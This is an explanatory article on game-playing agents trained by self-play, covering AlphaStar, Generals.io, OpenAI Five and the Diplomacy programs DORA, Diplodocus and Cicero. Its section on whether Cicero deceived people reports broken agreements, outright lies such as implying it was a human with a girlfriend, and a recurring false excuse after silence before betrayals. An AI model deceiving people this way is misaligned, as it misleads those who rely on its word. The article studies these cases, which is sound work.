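AlphaStar's first matches against professionals started a dispute about fairness. In December 2018, an earlier version beat TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. It could see details anywhere on the visible map without moving a camera, and it had looser speed limits than the final version. It could play only one race, on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to move a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

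Surprise may also have helped AlphaStar win. It built unusually large numbers of some units, such as Stalkers and Drones. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the researcher Vanessa Volz pointed out that the professionals had trouble reacting to unfamiliar strategies, which does not prove that AlphaStar out-thought them.

The final version of AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute with a peak of 587, while human players averaged 165 with a peak of 1,814. These counts do not measure precision. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere, and it could aim more accurately outside the camera view than people could. TLO considered the conditions fair, although he was one of the paper's authors.

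Extra speed did not make the agent stronger in the simplified tests. Halving the limit on actions reduced its rating by only 4 points, while removing the limit reduced it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unlimited agent spends its training refining how it controls its units instead of learning varied strategies. The camera did reduce performance, as the imitation agent beat the elite built-in opponent 87% of the time with it and 96% without it.

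TLO also noticed that the final version did not always "catch everything at the same time" when he attacked in several places. The Battle.net games were a poor test for deeper weaknesses, because AlphaStar was anonymous and its opponents could not practise against it. Inside the league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents beat more of the test agents that followed 17 strategies chosen by hand. This is evidence that the league made the main agents more robust. But all the exploiters started from human imitation, so they may have missed winning strategies far from human play, like the ring that beat KataGo at Go.

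### A real-time game without human data or a league

Generals.io is a browser strategy game that is simpler than StarCraft. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Both players move at the same time, twice a second. They see only their own squares and the adjacent ones, but know the total size of the opponent's land and army. Capturing a neutral castle weakens a player's army for a while but produces more units later, so players face some of the same choices between attack and investment as in StarCraft.

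The first learning agent for Generals.io needed several of the aids that AlphaStar had used. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes how the agent started by imitating 16,320 human games. Self-play then always led to the same aggressive style, which good defenders could beat. Straka added reward shaping, which gave the agent rewards for being ahead in land, army and castles, and a pool of three past opponents. The agent reached the top 25 on the game's public ladder, but won only about 10% of its games against the very best humans.

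Straka blamed a slow simulator that produced about 3,500 steps per second. A new simulator ran the whole game on a single GPU at more than 40 million steps per second. With that much experience, the second agent did without imitation, reward shaping and past opponents. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from random weights using PPO with an entropy bonus. It played only against its current self and was rewarded only for the result of the game.

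After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The 189–67 record is a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's Battle.net games, because the human knew the opponent was a program and had 256 games to look for a weakness. The agent has since dropped to second place, after other people began building on its published code.

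The agent still had some help. On a full-size map, a random player almost never finds the enemy general, so training began with the generals two to six steps apart. The distance grew in five stages to between 17 and 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against a random player. The researchers also chose what it remembered about earlier turns, such as where it had seen the enemy general.

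The program that played on the ladder used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets, which is also one purpose of a league. After the early part of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, though its lead had shrunk to 32 points by the end.

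Reward shaping still sped up early learning. In a smaller experiment, agents with shaping were 150 Elo points ahead of agents without it after 24 hours and 90 points ahead after 48. The researchers expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training. They did not compare plain self-play with a league, so a league might have made the agent even stronger.

Generals.io, where self-play games last about 730 turns on average, shows that real time, hidden information and long games do not by themselves make human data or a league necessary. But Generals.io is much easier to explore than StarCraft II. A player chooses a square and one of nine actions, which gives at most 4,761 possible moves, compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft II. A random player can also win by luck when the generals are placed close together, while a StarCraft player would still have to build an army first.

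The Generals.io agent also trained on 260 billion steps, compared with 10 billion for AlphaStar's test without human games. A step is not equivalent in the two games, but the comparison suggests that AlphaStar's test may have been too short to show what self-play from scratch can do.

### Has anyone done it in StarCraft?

Warcraft III is closer to StarCraft II, since players also have to build a base and an army. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the developer ToraxXx trained an agent on one desktop computer. The agent won 90% of its games against the game's "insane" opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games. This made early wins possible without human games to copy, but the agent relied on an opponent that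 the game's designers had written. Beating a built-in opponent is also much easier than beating a professional. AlphaStar's imitation agent beat StarCraft II's built-in elite opponent in 96% of games, but 16% of human players still ranked above it.

No published program appears to have reached AlphaStar's level in StarCraft II without learning from human games. Tencent's TStarBots were the closest early alternative. They beat a built-in opponent that cheats, but The Next Web reports that they trained only for Zerg against Zerg on one map. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the bots' designers also wrote high-level actions by hand, which left far fewer steps for the agents to discover.

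Later projects mostly kept AlphaStar's approach. DI-star, an open-source project listed on Ecosyste.ms, reports a Grandmaster-level agent for Zerg against Zerg that also began with human games. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 to 2024 that refined the league. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used far less computing power, training agents first by imitation and then against built-in opponents. One agent trained only against the "easy" opponent did moderately well against the "hard" one. The project left self-play for future work.

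The most direct challenge to AlphaStar's approach may come from Pluto, a program for Brood War. Its project page, *Pluto*, describes a single neural network that learned through self-play, plays all three races, and controls everything from the economy to individual units. Brood War has the same basic structure as StarCraft II, so a strong agent trained this way would be much better evidence than one for Generals.io.

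Pluto's developers have released only a test version, without match results or training details, and do not state whether the network started from random weights. Pluto chooses its opening from a list of named strategies, based on which have worked against the same opponent before. If people wrote that list, it supplies some of the knowledge that AlphaStar took from human games. The release therefore shows that someone has built a self-play agent for the full game, but not yet how well it plays or how much it learned without human knowledge.

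## How far did plain self-play carry OpenAI Five in Dota 2?

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. It learned mostly by playing against the current version of itself, without imitating human games or using specialised exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league. But it played a reduced version of Dota 2, and its developers rewarded it for much more than winning.

### The task

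In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold and experience that make the hero stronger. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

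*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. A game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, so the program took about 20,000 steps per game, compared with 150 moves in Go. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, and had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

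OpenAI limited the program to 17 of the 117 heroes and did not let it use items that let one player control several units. The program also relied on hand-written rules to buy items, choose which abilities to improve, and steer the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

### The training loop

Five copies of the same neural network, which had 159 million weights, each controlled one hero. Each copy received an input identifying its hero. The network was recurrent, meaning that each copy carried its own memory from one step to the next, so it could take account of enemies that had moved out of sight.

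The network started from random weights and trained with PPO, without any search. The system used human games only to make training more varied. It sometimes swapped a hero's usual items for others, drawn according to how often people buy them for that hero.

The current network played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%. OpenAI (2018) introduced the older opponents to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its latest version but forgets how to play against anything else. Each past version i had a score q_i, and the system chose it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Whenever the current network beat version i, the score changed to

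q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i)

where N is the number of past versions. If the current network lost, the score stayed the same. Rarely chosen versions play fewer games, and dividing by p_i makes up for this. Each score therefore falls in proportion to the current network's win rate against that version, and the versions that still cause trouble come up more often. Berner and colleagues report no run without past opponents, so their results don't show how much these helped.

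### Rewards and team spirit

If the only reward came from winning, the program would have to work out which of 20,000 steps had mattered. OpenAI therefore used reward shaping, based on what the developers knew about good play. These are some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
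| Destroying an outermost enemy tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |

The system then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. Otherwise, two copies could both score well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that training would otherwise neglect the opening. As a result, a win is worth as much to a hero as gaining 833 gold at the start of the game, or about 3,900 gold after 30 minutes.

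Individual rewards can make a hero selfish. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controls how much the heroes share. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · ρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With team spirit (τ) at 0.3, the earner receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the aim of the game, but it rewards a hero for things its teammates did, which makes it harder to learn which actions were good. In a test of early training, τ = 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over its main run.

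The developers also gradually lengthened the program's horizon, the period over which it added up future rewards, from one minute to 14. In a separate test, they took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting version rose for horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns.

Shaped rewards only approximate the goal of winning. While looking for a bug, a developer found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues think training had not produced this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

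### Fresh data for a ten-month run

OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the program had about 45,000 years of Dota experience by the end. It needed only one network evaluation per hero at each step, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 per move, so updating the network took a much larger share of the cost, about 30%. Choosing actions and running the game took another 30% each.

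Berner and colleagues used smaller training runs of about a week to measure what affected learning speed. They rated agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate.

The batch size is the amount of game data used for each update of the weights. With about 983,000 steps per batch instead of 123,000, the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Because each update used eight times as much data, the agent needed about 3.2 times as much computing in total to reach that rating. The main run used batches of up to 3 million steps.

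Old data slowed learning severely. At first, the machines playing the games sent data only after a game ended. Some of it was hours old, and the network had changed thousands of times since the game was played, so updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched new weights about once a minute. Even data that was about eight network versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly.

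Yet AlphaGo Zero learned well from a replay window of about seven hours of play. Its training targets came from search, and a good move found by search usually remains good after the network changes. PPO estimates whether an action did better than the current policy's average, so data from an older policy can push the weights in the wrong direction.

Reusing data also hurt training. Using each sample two or three times on average made learning take about twice as long. At about six times, the agent seemed to get stuck below a rating of 75, worse than a simple scripted program. The researchers raised reuse by running fewer games at the same time, so less varied data may explain part of the effect.

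An average of 0.57 uses per sample worked slightly better than an average of 1, even though it meant discarding data. The system picks samples at random, so some are reused at either average. If the picks are independent, about 26% of samples are used more than once at an average of 1, compared with 11% at 0.57.

However, a run that used only data from the current network learned about as much per update but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150, because machines had to wait for one another.

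### Surgery and Rerun

Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and inputs. Restarting training after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed methods, called surgery, for transferring what a trained network had learned to a modified one.

The simplest case is adding an input. If a layer computes y = Wx from its old inputs x, the enlarged layer computes y = Wx + Vx′, where x′ contains the new inputs and V their weights. Setting V to zero leaves the network's play unchanged at first, and training can then adjust V if the new inputs are useful. Zero weights did not work for doubling the size of the network's memory, because the new memory units would all have stayed identical. The team gave them small random weights instead, as large as possible without noticeably weakening play.

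When the team suddenly gave the network control over buying dead heroes back into the game, it used this option badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games full of this mistake. The team therefore introduced new actions in a small share of games and slowly raised that share to 100%.

OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries. One moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with the world champions. But the surgery methods could not easily remove anything, so the network kept some obsolete inputs.

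After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights using only the final setup. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the match. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. The figures cover only the computing used to update the agents, not to play the games. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped.

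Surgery therefore saved time during development but left the agent weaker than a fresh start would have. But Rerun could not have replaced the first run, because its settings came from ten months of experiments. The order of changes also mattered. The item Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, made Rerun worse until the team banned it. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, because it had received the item only after its team spirit reached 1. All the published matches against people came before Rerun, so its advantage over OpenAI Five is weak evidence of how much better it would have done against human teams.

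### Results against people

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

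The program lost the third game on 5 August after the audience chose its heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the network's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before play began.

The two losses later that month came at The International, the main annual tournament. OpenAI had just removed a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. These couriers had kept bringing healing items, which let the program attack without pause. The program had trained for only six days with the normal single courier, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) did not attribute the losses to the change and called for more training and bug fixes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes how both human teams trapped the program's heroes in situations it had not learned to escape.

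By April the program had received eight times as much training. Its two wins over OG are weak evidence on their own, since an equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time. In a blog post on the match, Irpan (2019) also noted that one ranking placed OG 11th at the time. But OpenAI Five had won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams since the previous August. A team no better than its opponents would win twelve in a row about once in 4,000 tries.

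After the match, OG's captain, N0tail, predicted that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and excluding them lowers the win rate to 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and one won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, that team avoided group fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes. It killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the team's base, which protected the buildings there because buildings are much tougher when no enemy creeps are near. It also used invisibility to escape and bought items that destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient.

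In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The winning method took skill, but ten straight wins suggest it was repeatable. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that the program did not learn during the event, so a team could keep using whatever worked. Human players found this weakness in four days without the help of a program trained to search for it, like the one the researchers had used against KataGo.

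### Restricted heroes, fast reactions and hand-made rewards

The small hero pool is the most serious limitation, and it also made choosing heroes much easier. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million team pairings, so OpenAI could calculate the program's chance of winning with each pairing in advance. A pool of 117 heroes would allow about 2 × 10^16.

Berner and colleagues report that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. However, the test games used only five heroes, so this doesn't show how well the agent had learned the rest. OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to OpenAI Five itself is better evidence. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, it played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI thought more training, a larger network or better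 matchmaking might solve this, but had not tested these ideas.

Critics also objected to the program's direct access to game data. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites a Motherboard article that called this "basically cheating", because people have to click on units one by one to see the same details. The paper also cites the researcher Mike Cook, who saw the program interrupt spells and coordinate abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans.

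Before the August 2018 matches, OpenAI had raised OpenAI Five's average reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It saw no change in how the program played and credited the program's strength to teamwork. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, while humans take about 250 to react to a simple visual signal. This largely answers the complaint that the program had faster reflexes, but it could still see everything at once. Berner and colleagues doubt that seeing everything at once mattered much, but they did not test an agent with a human-like view. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar's imitation agent was weaker when it had to move a camera.

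OpenAI tested whether the hand-made rewards were necessary. In the one-on-one version of Dota 2, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly, but reached the level of semi-professionals. In the five-on-five game, a similar agent reached a rating of 155 in a small run, enough to beat a scripted program consistently but far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. Agents can therefore learn a good deal of Dota 2 through self-play from results alone, though nobody has shown that they would reach professional level that way.

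OpenAI retired the program from competition after the OG match. No later system appears to have played Dota 2 at a professional level with all its heroes.

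## Why was self-play alone not enough in Diplomacy?

A Diplomacy player needs help from people who learned the game separately. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, because its heroes were copies of one network and any habit they picked up in training also suited their teammates. Researchers at Meta used self-play alone to train a program that beat top humans in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but a program trained the same way did badly in the full game among agents that had learned from humans.

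### A game of temporary alliances

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and need 18 to win. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs, but their promises aren't binding. They then secretly write an order for every unit, and all the orders take effect at once.

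An attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit supports it, and the support order must name the exact move. Units can support other players' units, so most of the negotiation is about who will support whom. In "no-press" Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players cannot talk, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting a unit that needs no help.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, the researchers score a player with C centres as C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. With final totals of 10, 8, 8 and 8, the leader gets 100/292, or 34%, and each player with 8 gets 22%. Seven equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

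### Two equilibria that do not mix

Suppose Anna and Ben are allies in a no-press game. Anna can attack a province to the west or one to the east, and Ben can support either attack. The attack succeeds only if they choose the same province, and success is worth 1 point to each of them:

| | Ben supports west | Ben supports east |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna attacks west** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna attacks east** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

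Both players choosing west is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing east. Suppose a self-play agent starts with a 51% chance of choosing west in either role. The average payoff is then 0.51 for west and 0.49 for east, so training raises the probability of west until the agent always chooses it. An agent that starts at 49% ends up always choosing east.

If human players choose east 90% of the time, the first agent earns only 0.1 on average with a human partner, while the second earns 0.9. More self-play cannot help the first agent, because it already earns the maximum with a copy of itself. If a game contains ten such choices and two agents settle each one at random, they will agree on all ten in only one of 1,024 games on average.

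In games with more than two players, such as Diplomacy, a strategy's worth can depend on which conventions the other players follow. Language is an extreme case, since two agents that invent their own code have no reason to arrive at English. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria have the same value.

### DORA

Early Diplomacy networks learned from human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 of them. A later program, SearchBot, added a search that looked one turn ahead.

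Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed the human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their program, DORA, trains in a loop like AlphaZero's but uses regret matching instead of tree search. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium for the current turn among the orders that DORA's policy network proposes.

A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so the policy network may never propose a good one. DORA therefore also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random and keeps any combination that does better against the current equilibrium. This is a version of the double oracle method.

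DORA first played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, on the full map. Against top human players, it won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 78% after a correction for luck. But it was still exploitable, as KataGo was in Go, and an opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of games.

The researchers then trained DORA for seven-player no-press games and placed one agent of one kind among six of another:

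| Other agent | One DORA among six of them | One of them among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Similar self-play agent started from human games | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Second DORA run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the 14.3% average when it played against six SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. The test itself partly explains these low scores, because six copies of one program share habits that an outsider lacks. The last row is the best evidence for incompatible conventions, because the two runs used the same method and differed only in their random numbers, yet neither could do well among copies of the other.

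Pluribus had needed no human games for six-player poker, where players have few opportunities to help each other.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Imitating people would solve the problem of conventions, but imitators are usually weaker than the people they copy. Starting self-play from an imitation network is not enough either, because the agent drifts away from human habits as it trains. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that keeps the human policy as a permanent reference. Each player i chooses the policy π_i that maximises

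u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · KL(π_i, τ_i)

- u_i is the player's expected reward when the others play π_−i.
- τ_i is the anchor, a policy that imitates humans.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty, which works like the pull in magnetic mirror descent.

If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

so an action becomes more likely if people often play it or if it earns more. Suppose people hold a position 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, although attacking earns 0.2 more:

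| Weight λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

The same penalty can also determine which convention the players settle on. In Anna and Ben's game, suppose the anchor for both players is to choose east 90% of the time. If λ is below about 0.18, the players can still settle on almost always choosing west. Above that value, only the human convention of choosing east is stable. AlphaStar used a similar penalty in StarCraft II, but mainly to help it explore.

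Jacob and colleagues used piKL during games with networks trained on human play. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than search without a penalty and scored slightly higher. The most likely order from DORA, which was trained by self-play alone, matched the human order only 29.1% of the time.

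### Diplodocus and the 200-game tournament

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, moved the penalty into the self-play loop. Their program, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does but uses piKL to calculate the policy for each turn. The anchor stays fixed throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a related 2022 paper, also does this so that the policy cannot drift away from human conventions.

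Players differ in how closely they follow common habits, so Diplodocus predicts their moves using random values of λ, which range from 0.0001 to 0.1 during a game. It chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to play whatever scores best against those predictions. On the first turn it uses a larger value, so it opens more like a human.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. The "High" version was trained with larger penalties than the "Low" version. The researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, a program trained to do as well as possible against a pure imitation of humans. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which, and they were paid by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

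| Participant | Games | Average score | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games. DORA scored 13%, close to the average for its human opponents, which must have been about 14.5%. Self-play alone therefore produced a roughly average player in this group, while the two Diplodocus agents scored twice as much as DORA.

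The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. In a test against a mixed pool of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot, with errors of only one percentage point. That result supports an advantage over BRBot, but not over people.

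Three experts reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". The experts criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once and for not expecting people to take revenge.

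The penalty did not stop Diplodocus from finding unusual strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports examples recalled by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's next Diplomacy program. When playing Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because a German navy seemed no threat to them. In one game as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, later recaptured it, and finished in a very strong position.

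Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas but not the full German opening, which commits everything to one alliance. A program that maximises its average score can accept an occasional disaster that a person would rather avoid.

### How Cicero joined talking and planning

Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, plays the full game with written negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planning program that decides what to do and a language model that writes messages to fit. The main steps are:

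1. **Predict.** An imitation model reads the board and Cicero's conversations and estimates what each player will do. piKL adjusts these estimates towards orders that would benefit that player.
2. **Plan.** Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a human would do after the same conversations.
3. **Set an intent.** For each message, it combines its own planned orders with orders it would like the recipient to give. It considers only orders that the recipient is likely to accept.
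4. **Write.** The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, turns this intent into a message.
5. **Filter.** Other models try to remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and moves its forces away. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England asks it to leave two valuable provinces as part of the truce, Cicero withdraws a fleet but keeps the provinces defended.

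Cicero learned to value positions and choose orders through self-play, with piKL keeping its play close to that of humans. Its language model learned from human games containing almost 13 million messages instead, because simulating conversations in every training game would have taken too much computation. To connect words to plans, the researchers labelled each message with the orders it seemed to imply. Experts rated 37% of the resulting model's messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% for a version that was given neither the board nor the intended orders.

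Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The opponents did not know they were facing a program, and no one said during play that they were. The short negotiation periods may have helped, since they left little time to question odd messages.

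### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this, arguing that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, broke agreements and told outright lies, including one that implied it was a person with a girlfriend.

Much of the disagreement over whether Cicero deceives players comes from what its design controls. Cicero's messages are supposed to match its plan when it writes them, but it can change the plan before the turn ends. A broken promise therefore does not by itself show that Cicero meant to deceive. Some false promises also got through, because the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a test. The plan covers only orders, so it could not stop Cicero from inventing details about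 a personal life.

Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. Zijlstra recalls that when it planned to betray someone, the filter rejected every honest message as harmful to its position, so it stopped writing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human games, where people say the same thing after a silence. The excuse often worked if Cicero used it only once with the same player.

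Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players promised an order and then did something else. Over 24 games, Cicero did this in 0.8% of its messages to humans, while humans did it in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of those from other humans. The counts of broken promises are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real and it missed others. They suggest that Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but they don't establish that it was honest.

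Its estimates of a move's value can also help expose deception by others. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses them to find proposals that are likely to be tricks.

### Better at tactics than at persuasion

Cicero won 20 of those 24 games. Each game had only two to four humans and Cicero filled the other seats, so it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games even if all players had been equally skilled. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than humans playing the same power, which is clearer evidence of its strength.

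To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient had not planned the suggested order but then gave it. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. The players knew that some opponents were programs and became fairly good at spotting them, so distrust of machines may explain part of the gap. Cicero also plans only the current turn's orders when it negotiates and does not consider how a message might affect a relationship later.

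The researchers then ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication, messages limited to game actions, added only 0.2 supply centres on average, and the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. This suggests Cicero's strength comes mainly from planning, but the result probably understates the value of talking to people, because copies of one program already share conventions and have less to arrange in words.

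### Language models since Cicero

Later work has used language models to choose orders as well as write messages. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play an equilibrium policy. It chooses the order for one unit at a time to avoid the huge number of combinations. It outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data, but that figure doesn't count the other text from which the language model had already learned a great deal.

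General-purpose models can also play the full game with no Diplomacy training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, improved the written description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models played best. Finishing a game is a much lower standard than what Cicero achieved against people, but these models can negotiate without a separate planning program.

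In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24. This may be partly because players in strong positions have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them.

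The three language models in the study used a different mix of tactics from humans. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players gained centres brought all three closer to human habits, especially in building rapport, giving compliments and apologising. The fine-tuned models did not play whole games, so the study doesn't show whether negotiating more like a human helps a model win.
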